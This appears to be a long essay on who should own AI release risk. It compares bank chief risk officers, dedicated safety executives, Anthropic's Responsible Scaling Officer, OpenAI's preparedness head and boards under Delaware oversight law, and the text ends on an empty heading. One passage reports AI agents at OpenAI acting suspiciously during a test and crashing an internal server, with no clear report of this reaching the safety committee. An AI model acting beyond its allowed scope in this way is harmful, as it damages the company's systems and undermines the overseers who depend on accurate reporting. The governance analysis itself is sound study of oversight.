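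Ellul and Yerramilli tried to remove this influence. They compared each bank with itself over time, which takes out any fixed culture, and the relationship for the full index held. It also held when they predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. They reasoned that those changes should affect the bank's later risk only through its own risk function. But banks of similar size often share regulators, investors and lines of business, which can change their risk directly. Ellul and Yerramilli say that both explanations matter in practice and are very hard to tell apart. Aebi and colleagues say that no valid method of this kind was available for their data.

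The Dodd-Frank studies mostly avoid the selection problem, since the banks didn't choose whether to comply. But a bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it may give that officer little power, and Balasubramanyan and colleagues could observe only whether a bank had an officer, not how much influence the officer had. Their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the appointment alone reduces risk, but it is compatible with strong officers doing so.

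*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* shows the same pattern. It reports no fall in risk at banks that the Dodd-Frank Act forced to create a risk committee, but lower risk at banks that had set one up voluntarily, especially when its members had more expertise in risk. In interviews, committee members described monitoring managers actively, though tasks that regulators required took up some of their capacity. However, Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hines and Peters, which found that the effect of voluntary committees was largely symbolic.

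An AI developer that voluntarily appoints a powerful risk officer may therefore be showing that it was already careful. A legal requirement might put many officers in companies that didn't want them. The bank results are also hard to apply to AI developers because most of these studies measure risk through the bank's own share price. A developer's shares could hold their value while its model harmed strangers, so even the favourable studies provide little evidence about the type of harm that matters most in the release case.

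### Can a generalist judge a dangerous model?

A chief risk officer who has spent twenty years on loans or insurance can't tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and the head of research could win most arguments by pointing that out.

Defenders reply that the officer judges the process. An officer with no training in biology can ask whether the testers had enough time and the right version of the model, and an outsider may ask more readily than a colleague would. The company can hire specialists for the technical judgement. Campos and colleagues recommend external auditors because internal audit teams may lack technical knowledge.

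The evidence on expertise is mixed. In *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau and Thum (2024) review research that followed their earlier study of German banks, which found that those with competent supervisory boards lost less in the financial crisis. But Aebi and colleagues describe work by Minton and others that found American banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. Afaneh's thesis found no relationship between risk officers' qualifications and any of the risks it examined. People who know a business well may be better at spotting its dangers, but also more comfortable with them.

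The reply about process works when the company already has a good protocol, but an officer without technical knowledge can't notice when everyone has overlooked an important test. So the officer needs at least a few staff who could have worked as evaluators. Some developers have gone further and appointed an officer whose only subject is AI.

### Does the officer make everyone else careless?

Pernell and her co-authors offer two explanations for the rise in derivatives. One, which they call organisational licensing, is that managers of trading desks did less to police themselves once the bank had an executive in charge of risk. Researchers at an AI developer might likewise skip a tedious check because they assume the risk team will catch any problem.

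Defenders of the independent officer can answer that licensing is a reason for the officer not to own the risk. A research chief who signs for the release and answers for the harm has nobody else to rely on. The title "chief risk officer" undermines this arrangement because it sounds like the person who owns the risk, and staff may not read the document that explains otherwise. A company could reduce the confusion by making the research chief certify the tests before the risk team sees them.

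It isn't clear how much of the rise in derivatives is due to licensing, because the main finding concerns what banks held, and the lower vigilance of trading managers is an interpretation of it. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant increase in derivatives trading among the four banks that Dodd-Frank forced to appoint a risk officer. This is weak evidence against licensing, because the sample is so small and bankers were probably warier of derivatives after 2010 anyway.

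The second explanation is about what the officers wanted. In an American Sociological Association release, Pernell says risk managers lost influence during the calm 1990s and rebranded themselves as people who could raise profits. They aimed for the highest return for a given amount of risk, and derivatives helped them take a bank right up to its permitted limits. Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wonders whether their officers had a different agenda or whether chief executives and investors there controlled them better.

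An independent officer at an AI developer could drift the same way. The officers who gain influence may be those who find a way for every launch to go ahead, and a company would have good commercial reasons to promote them. Such an officer would see a score of 57% as three points of unused room. Keeping the officer's bonus separate from launches and revenue would weaken that temptation, as would having the board, which hires the officer, set the officer's pay.

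## The case for a dedicated safety executive

The argument for a dedicated safety executive is that this person can understand a new model as well as the research chief does but, with no product to ship, doesn't share the research chief's reasons to launch it. A chief risk officer can also challenge a launch but may not understand the model.

A dedicated safety executive can also give AI risk their full attention, whereas a bank's chief risk officer would have to handle it alongside loans, trading and fraud. The safety executive can spend the months before a launch arguing about the testing protocol, and can probably recruit evaluators who would not want to work for a former credit officer.

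An executive who runs no product has only the engineers and computing power that colleagues grant. Whether such an executive owns any risk depends on the powers of the post, which vary a lot.

### A chief AI risk officer

Charles Cresson Wood, a lawyer and consultant, proposes a "chief AI risk officer" in an article for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff. Wood is writing about companies that use AI, where a chief AI officer often both promotes the technology and manages its risks. Wood expects that officer to concentrate on getting systems working and out to market. No one would then be responsible for slower problems, such as a serious flaw in a model that a whole industry depends on, or AI agents at rival firms that learn to fix prices.

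Wood's main evidence is an analogy with security and privacy chiefs. When they report to the chief information officer, Wood argues, profit and other business goals frequently override their concerns. Wood therefore proposes that the new officer report through risk management, compliance or the legal department. That would make the officer a second-line specialist, perhaps working for the chief risk officer, so the new role could supplement an independent risk officer as easily as replace one.

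Wood gives no figures on whether companies had fewer breaches after they moved their security chiefs. Wood suggests that combining the two AI jobs helps explain why about 85% of AI projects fail, but projects fail for many reasons, and a failed project doesn't necessarily harm anyone. Wood also sells ready-made AI risk policies.

Alspach (2026), in *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer*, reports a similar view from Ryan Whelan, who heads cyber intelligence at the consulting firm Accenture. Whelan wants one named executive, backed by the board, because companies usually discuss AI security some time after they discuss using AI to speed up the business. Whelan is open to the security chief taking the job, but concedes that whoever holds it may feel they are "fighting an uphill battle" and says they should lean on the general counsel and the chief risk officer. An executive who needs that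 much help to be heard probably isn't making the decisions.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer in its first safety framework, in September 2023. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose July version was still current in December, the officer has six listed duties:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models
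- checking major contracts against the policy
- overseeing how the company carries the policy out, including whether the work gets enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports of breaches
- deciding how to interpret the policy where it is unclear

The power to interpret is listed last but matters more than that suggests. If a model scored 57% against a threshold of 60%, the officer would decide whether a margin of three percentage points is safe.

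The officer can probably block a release. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the officer approve the report together and make the "ultimate determination" about the resulting development and deployment plans. Read literally, the policy lets either of them stop those plans by withholding approval. However, it has no rule for resolving disagreements between them, and the joint procedure applies to the reports, which do not come out with every launch. Between reports, the officer has to rely on the general duty to approve "relevant" decisions.

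The board usually learns of a decision afterwards. The chief executive and the officer send the decision, the report and internal criticism of the report to the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The board and the trust have to approve a report in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the risk anyway. An officer who lost an argument with the chief executive could raise it with the directors or trustees, but the policy does not create a formal right of appeal.

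Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough, so the officer now has fewer fixed rules to enforce. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that Anthropic kept the post and suggest that it could easily add a requirement for the board to approve models above a certain level of capability. An April revision instead gave more power to the trust, which can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

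Neither of the two people Anthropic has announced as Responsible Scaling Officer is a specialist with no product to ship. Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, held the post until October 2024, when Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) named Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, as his successor. Both are co-founders who know the models deeply, but they have much the same conflict of interest as any research chief.

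Being a co-founder does protect the officer from dismissal. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, the seven co-founders will jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The trust will separately elect a majority of the directors. A chief executive would find it awkward to remove a fellow founder for refusing to approve a model. A hired successor would have no such protection, because the policy does not cover who appoints, dismisses or pays the officer. But founders presumably own a lot of stock, which could lose value if an important model were delayed for a long time.

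Some evidence suggests that the system catches mistakes. Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes lists ways the company broke the letter of its first framework. It completed one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests left out basic methods of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try a problem several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but this was a self-assessment.

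### OpenAI's head of preparedness and Microsoft's responsible AI chief

OpenAI's equivalent post was more junior. The head of preparedness led the technical work under the company's safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The job was in the Safety Systems team, so there was at least one manager between its holder and the company's leaders. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted someone to work on hacking, biological capabilities and the safety of self-improving systems. OpenAI advertised pay of about $550,000 a year plus equity.

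OpenAI's head of preparedness could not block a release, because that decision belonged to the company's leadership. The post also changed hands quickly. Aleksander Mądry set up the preparedness team in 2023, and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI had moved him to another research job by July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela later led the team, but by April 2025 he had left the post to become an intern on a healthcare project at the company. OpenAI was looking for a new head that December. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and The Next Web reports that the role lasted about five months under him.

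Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer has a broader remit, covering discrimination, privacy and misuse as well as catastrophic risks. Natasha Crampton, a lawyer, has led the company's Office of Responsible AI since 2019. The office is part of the legal and public affairs division under Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. It writes company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses of AI. In 2022 Microsoft stopped offering software that claimed to read people's emotions from their faces, as part of bringing its products into line with those rules. The change came from a standard that applied to every team, not from one officer refusing a launch.

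| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI: head of preparedness | Microsoft: Chief Responsible AI Officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder block a release? | Probably, by withholding approval | No | No published power to do so alone |
| Can the holder go straight to the board? | Shares decisions with the board, but has no stated right of appeal | No published right | No published right |
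| Can the chief executive dismiss the holder? | No published rule; both announced holders were co-founders | No published protection; OpenAI reassigned two holders | No published protection |
| Does pay depend on launches? | Not public, but founders' shares gain from successful launches | Salary plus equity, so indirectly | Not public |

None of the companies has published a rule that would stop its chief executive from removing an inconvenient safety executive. FINMA requires Swiss banks to give their chief risk officers that protection.

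### The release decision with a safety executive in charge

Suppose the safety executive can veto the launch of the model that scored 57%. Nine days before the planned launch, the evaluators admit that they gave the model only one attempt at each task. The executive knows that repeated attempts often raise scores by several points, and refuses to approve the launch until the team reruns the tests.

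A veto also lets the executive bargain. The company might launch on time for a small group of vetted customers while its engineers build the extra protections, or switch off the model's help with laboratory work for two months. The research chief has a reason to suggest such compromises, because the alternative is no launch. The executive also fully owns the risk: if they approve the model and someone uses it to make a weapon, they made the decision and can fairly be asked to explain it.

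The veto has weaknesses too. The written threshold is 60%, so the executive is blocking a model that passed, based on a technical judgement that the chief executive may see as fussy. The company can accept the veto or replace the executive with someone less worried about three points. An executive who expects to be replaced may let this model through and save the veto for a much clearer case. The executive could also be too cautious, like a risk officer with a general veto. The company could limit this by requiring written reasons and having the veto lapse after a few weeks unless the board renews it.

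Without a veto, a safety executive might send a memo recommending another month of testing. The research chief replies that the model is below the threshold, the chief executive agrees, and the launch goes ahead. The safety executive can accept this, complain to a director or resign. If the model then causes harm, reporters and lawyers will look first for the person with "safety" in their title. The memo might protect the executive, but only if it becomes public, and the company's lawyers may have discouraged frank memos because a court could read them later.

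In that version, the chief executive owns the risk and the safety executive only advises, despite the title. The safety executive's strongest leverage may be a threat to resign, which works only once.

### Why safety leaders left

Many senior safety staff have left OpenAI or changed jobs there since 2024. They have given mixed reasons, though critics of the company often take the moves as proof that safety staff had no power. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and has accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". John Schulman left for Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment, and said publicly that a lack of support at OpenAI was not the reason. Miles Brundage, the head of AGI Readiness, left in October to work independently and publish more freely. Lilian Weng, the vice president of research and safety, left in November after seven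 years and said she wanted to try something new.

The departures continued in 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned within days of each other in February and issued public warnings. Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI in July, as the company placed its safety teams under research. In August, The Irish Times reported that OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left after less than a year (*OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, 2026). David Robinson, who had written OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in October and blamed the company's culture.

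Of these reasons, only Leike's and Robinson's are complaints about OpenAI's priorities, and both concern the company as a whole. Neither describes a safety executive who tried to stop a particular launch and lost. It is reasonable to infer, though not established, that people with real power over launches would complain less about their pace.

Ordinary turnover explains part of the record of safety leaders' departures. Twelve executives left OpenAI in roughly the first eight months of 2026, according to a Business Insider count cited by The Next Web. They included the chief revenue officer, who announced her exit eight months into the job, and the chief executive of applications, who stepped down because of illness. Safety specialists are also in demand elsewhere. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, noted in July that several former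 OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic. A fair test would compare how long safety leaders and other executives stay at the same company. A list of well-known resignations doesn't allow that comparison because it leaves out the safety leaders who stayed.

Fear about AI does not reliably make people quit. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity this decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a blog post very critical of Anthropic, reports that Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment work there, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10% within ten years.

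The transfers inside OpenAI are better evidence of how much power the post has than the resignations are. Mądry and Scandinaro both stayed at the company, so a better offer elsewhere can't explain why they left the post. OpenAI's managers could move the head of preparedness to other work at will, and no published rule required the board's consent. The managers' motives are unknown, and Scandinaro's new subject, AI that improves itself, is a serious one.

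### The Uber and SolarWinds cases

The job of safety executive at an AI company is too new for anyone to know how often the people who hold it would take the blame for other people's decisions. Two American cases alarmed chief security officers, whose job is similar because they also guard against rare disasters while depending on other departments for money and cooperation.

In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had recently testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating an earlier breach at the company. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC. A new chief executive disclosed the breach in 2017 and fired Sullivan.

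A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge imposed three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Uber avoided prosecution by admitting that its staff had hidden the breach and agreeing to cooperate. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time of the payment, knew about the breach but never faced charges.

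The other case began when Russian hackers hid malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose customers included many US government agencies. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge threw out most of the claims in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 and cannot bring them again. Brown paid no penalty but spent two years as a defendant in a fraud case.

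Sullivan's crime was concealing the breach, and the SEC's complaint against Brown was about what SolarWinds told the public, so neither case was brought simply because a security chief had been hacked. Sullivan also had enough authority to approve the payment. The scapegoating argument is stronger when it concerns who escaped punishment, since Uber's chief executive knew of the breach and was not charged, while Sullivan got a criminal record.

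Security chiefs took the cases as a warning. In surveys of about 1,600 of them by the security company Proofpoint, 66% said in 2024 that they worried about personal liability, up from 62% a year earlier, before the SEC sued Brown. In 2024, 72% also said they would not join a company that didn't insure its directors and officers. The four-point rise is small, and Proofpoint asked about feelings and intentions, so the answers don't show whether anyone turned down a job, or became more honest or more secretive at work. But good candidates for a safety post at an AI company have plenty of other offers, and a few refusals could leave the job to someone less able.

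### Can formal powers and legal protection answer the objection?

Defenders of the post reply that scapegoating is a flaw in how companies design the job. An executive who can veto a launch can't complain of being blamed for someone else's decision. The company can also promise to pay legal costs, buy insurance, and require the board's consent before the chief executive dismisses or reassigns the safety executive. A written record of every objection would make it harder to misrepresent the safety executive's position after an accident.

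Insurance and a supportive employer matter a great deal to a security chief in Brown's position, who needs lawyers for two years and then wins. They would have done little for Sullivan, and should not have, because no sensible policy protects an executive who hides a breach from an investigator. Protection should cover decisions that executives make openly and get wrong, but not decisions they conceal.

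Protection can go too far, though. If the company covers every cost and nobody can remove the safety executive, the executive answers to no one and loses nothing by giving a careless approval. The board should keep the power to dismiss the executive, but should have to record its reasons.

A harder problem is that a company can respect all the executive's formal powers and still withhold the resources and time needed to use them. It can cut the evaluators' computing budget, leave vacancies open or tell the executive about a model too late to test it properly. Anthropic's officer has a duty to oversee whether the work gets sufficient resources, so at least someone is responsible for noticing a shortage, but the officer still has to get the money from colleagues. The Uber and SolarWinds cases offer no guidance here because both were about what people disclosed.

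The scapegoat objection is decisive against a safety executive without a veto, because that person may take the blame for a launch that other people approved. It is much weaker if the executive has a veto and legal cover, and the board controls their dismissal. None of the three companies has published terms that combine all of these, and a candidate would be wise to ask for them before signing the contract.

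## The case for the chief executive and the board

A safety executive's veto, budget and protection from dismissal all come from the chief executive and the board, who can usually take them back. People who would put ownership at the top argue that the chief executive and the board therefore still own the risk. A research chief can delay a model but can't decide that the company will miss its revenue forecast and defend that decision to investors. A risk officer can object to rushed testing but can't replace the research chief who keeps rushing it. If only the chief executive and the board can make these decisions, naming someone below them as risk owner shifts the blame to a person who lacks the power to act.

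The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework fits this argument closely. It gives final release decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person accepts whatever risk remains after the safeguards and sets the resources for safety work. Leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Only the board can reverse Leadership's decisions.

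Delegated power can still be real, though, because a chief executive may hesitate to overrule a respected deputy, especially if the rules require written reasons. The argument also shows only who holds the power. A chief executive is likely to want the launch at least as much as the research chief does, so the case for making the chief executive responsible depends on a board that can demand an explanation and reverse a bad decision.

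### What Delaware law expects of directors

Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where courts have developed a duty for directors to oversee risk. The duty is named after a 1996 decision about Caremark, a healthcare company. Shareholders enforce it by suing on the company's behalf, so any money they win goes to the company.

A plaintiff has to describe specific facts that suggest bad faith, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The two main ways to do this are to show that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for bringing legal and other risks to their attention, or that they had a system and knowingly ignored its warnings. Carelessness is not enough. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes the judge in the 1996 case,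 who called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

*Marchand v. Barnhill*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 2019, shows what can meet the standard. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria traced to ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, set no regular time to discuss it and did not require managers to report on it. Blue Bell replied that it followed government food rules and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court let the case proceed because the board of a company that makes only ice cream has to make some effort to monitor food safety.

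A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning in the first Boeing suit. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and in 2021 the judge allowed shareholders to sue the directors, who had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and left managers to choose what to report. The parties settled that year for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of another Boeing jet in flight, and shareholders sued again. The same judge dismissed that case in August 2026, with no chance to refile, according to Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after an accident that makes headlines. Boeing's board had created a safety committee in 2019, which probably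 made it harder to argue that the board had no system for overseeing safety. An AI developer's board could likewise protect itself by putting safety on its agenda, even if it never stopped a model.

### Officers have the duty too

In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to executives who are not directors, in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's from 2015 until it dismissed him in 2019, alleging that he ignored widespread sexual harassment and took part in it. The judge reasoned that a board depends on officers to pass on relevant information in time. An officer's duty normally covers his or her own area, while a chief executive's covers the whole company.

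A research chief or safety executive at a Delaware company therefore has a legal duty to report serious warnings in their area. A research chief who knew the evaluators had run out of time and deliberately hid it from the board would face much greater legal risk than one who honestly thought a week was enough for the evaluation.

But the board decides whether the company sues its own officers, unless the shareholders can show that the directors are unable to judge the matter fairly. The McDonald's shareholders failed to show this, so the court dismissed the whole case five weeks after finding that the duty applied to Fairhurst, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) explains. An officer's legal accountability therefore depends heavily on the board's willingness to enforce it.

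### How often these suits succeed

Few oversight suits get past the opening stage, and those that do tend to settle. Delaware judges have recently allowed some to continue, including one concerning Regions Bank, which had paid a $50 million penalty and about $141 million to customers, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action*. In January 2026 the court let shareholders pursue claims against a company's directors and chief executive over sexual misconduct.

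Hardly any of these claims reach trial. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers did in July 2025, perhaps the first such trial involving a public company's directors, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, but the parties settled on the second day. The Blue Bell trial ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), written days later, expected the directors to win, although their testimony had raised doubts about the company's system for reporting warnings.

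No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The law firm Akin Gump argues in *Does AI Care About Caremark?* that a patchwork of lower-level controls would not satisfy the duty of oversight, and that boards need to look at AI risk across the whole company.

Such a claim would also be hard to win because most successful oversight suits involve broken laws, and Delaware judges are reluctant to treat a bad business gamble as disloyalty. In 2009 they dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market. Releasing a model that scored just below its threshold may break no law, though California's SB-53 could give plaintiffs a stronger case if a developer ignored a threshold the model had clearly reached. Even a successful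 suit would recover the company's losses, not those of the people the model harmed.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The law does little to make a board use its powers, and OpenAI's experience suggests that formal powers are not enough either. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled the company, with no duty to maximise investors' profits. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors, but it gave the public almost no detail. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back in five days, and three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board.

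The employees could force the board to reverse its decision without going to court, because they could make the company worthless by leaving. Many of them also expected to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A board that dismisses a popular chief executive needs enough staff and investors to stay, and no corporate charter can guarantee that.

The episode tested the most drastic power a board has, and the directors used it badly. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, had been thinking about concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to testimony in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Yet the board had no convincing public explanation ready and no successor whom the staff would accept. The dispute was mainly about honesty and leadership, so it gives little indication of what would have happened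 if the board had delayed one model by two months, a decision employees are much less likely to resign over.

OpenAI then changed its structure in stages. In December 2023 it first published its safety framework, which put the board at the top of the hierarchy for risk decisions, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. In May 2024 it created a Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman and could only make recommendations to the full board. That September Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, became its chair. The committee gained the power, together with the full board, to delay a release, and senior managers had to brief it on the safety evaluations of major models, as The Decoder reported.

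### The Safety and Security Committee's powers

The committee's current powers come from the agreement that allowed OpenAI to become a more conventional company in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require extra protections or halt a release even when a model is below the thresholds in the company's framework. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

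On safety and security issues, the agreement also requires the company's board to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. This complicates the argument that the chief executive and board should own AI risk because only they can trade revenue against safety. OpenAI's directors have the authority to accept lost revenue, but they may not count shareholders' losses as a reason to launch.

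The committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no resistance. Its requests for more data had delayed other releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but points out that nobody outside knows when or why the committee acted. The delays could have lasted a few days or several months.

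The committee's independence is limited because most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. The agreement requires two exceptions. Kolter is one, and Paul Christiano, who had worked on testing advanced models for the US government, became the other in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical assessment, counts only two such exceptions among 11 directors. Christiano has unusual expertise and shows little complacency. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warned of a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term and wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce it enough.

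### Anthropic's trust and companies that founders control

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works mainly by choosing directors. It has five trustee seats and holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove part of the board. According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis joined as its seventh member. The trust also receives advance notice of certain major board actions (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

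The trust's best-known uses of its powers are appointments, which are easier than removing a director or fighting the chief executive, and the directors it appoints don't have to follow its wishes. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a more basic doubt, since a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Defenders can reply that some override is sensible because trustees also make mistakes. Whether the override is a safeguard or a loophole depends on how large the majority must be and who holds the shares. The co-founders' 50.1% of most votes probably wouldn't be a supermajority by itself, but it would take them most of the way to one.

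At companies that a founder controls outright, the board is even weaker. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive and holds a majority of the votes, so he could replace any directors who tried to dismiss him. OpenAI might have ended up in a similar position. Musk testified that in its early days he wanted a majority stake and four of its seven board seats, though he expected both to shrink as other shareholders joined, according to PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. When a founder has control, it is clear who owns the risk, but nobody inside the company can impose consequences for the founder's decisions.

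### The release decision at board level

With nine days to launch and a score of 57%, a board can act only if someone tells it within a day or two. A board that waits for its next scheduled meeting would probably learn of the problem after the launch. AI evaluations can change a company's view of a model quickly. OpenAI reached its August 2026 conclusion about Astra's hacking abilities after a few days of results and announced it the next day, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

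A workable timetable might look like this:

| Days to launch | Who reports | What the board's safety committee needs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The lead evaluator, directly to the committee's chair | The score, its four-point margin of error, the single week of testing, and whether the team tested the version that will ship |
| 8 | The research chief | A written case for launching, including why more testing would be unlikely to raise the score above 60% |
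| 7 | The risk officer or safety executive | Whether the testing followed the protocol, and any objection |
| 7 | The finance chief | The cost of a two-month delay, and of a limited release to vetted customers |
| 5 | The chief executive | A recommendation, with the alternatives the chief executive rejected |
| 4 | The committee | A recorded vote with reasons |

The evaluator has to report directly to the committee before the chief executive does. Otherwise, the committee will probably see only the one-page summary and never learn that there was a choice to make.

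The committee, unlike any single executive, could then approve a limited release, pay for the extra protections out of next year's budget, and tell the chief executive that the missed forecast will not reduce anyone's bonus. That last step may matter most, since it gives the research chief less to lose by answering honestly.

At OpenAI, the committee could halt this model even though 57 is below 60. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would usually decide, and the board would learn of the decision afterwards. At a company like Meta, the directors could argue with the founder but could hardly overrule him.

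### Can a board know enough to decide?

Boards depend on managers for information, as the McDonald's judge accepted, and managers have reasons to leave out bad news. OpenAI's break-in shows that staff may also fail to recognise bad news. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier failures. Kolter has a right to the safety information that the company's board receives, but that right doesn't help if the board receives none.

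Defenders of board ownership reply that a company can give directors their own sources of information. The California agreement entitles OpenAI's nonprofit to free access to the company's staff, models and research, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement over what the nonprofit reasonably needs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. If it has none, it could add them under its existing powers.

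Outside assessors are another source of information for directors, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot with four of them appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. The law firm Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* suggests that AI tools could make directors less dependent on managers. These tools would help a director find a troubling paragraph in a 300-page report, but only if managers had included it.

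Employees may be the best source, if they are willing to talk. A week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. They are parties to the dispute, so their account is not neutral. But a board that relies on candid evaluators has good reason to find out for itself how the company treats them, and to review any dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect.

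### Does a shared decision leave nobody to blame?

When 11 people approve a release, each can say they relied on the others. A British parliamentary inquiry into banking made the same complaint about collective decisions. Delaware law doesn't solve this, because it punishes bad faith, and most directors who make a poor decision together act in good faith.

One reply is to name the chief executive as the risk owner, who still answers to the board. British regulators have found such personal accountability compatible with a board's collective responsibility. The arrangement works less well if the board makes the decision, because it must then oversee its own choice, like a credit officer who has countersigned a loan. It is better for the chief executive to sign off on the release and for the board's committee to have the power to stop it, with each member's vote recorded.

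Directors need someone to answer to. Shareholders can vote most boards out, but they may be more likely to punish directors for a delay than for a risk that fell on outsiders. OpenAI's directors also answer to a public official. Members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet the California Attorney General's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter and the attorney general were the only people the agreement named. So the state will at least know whom to contact first if the committee lets through a model it should have stopped.

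## The case for making every executive answer for AI in his or her own area

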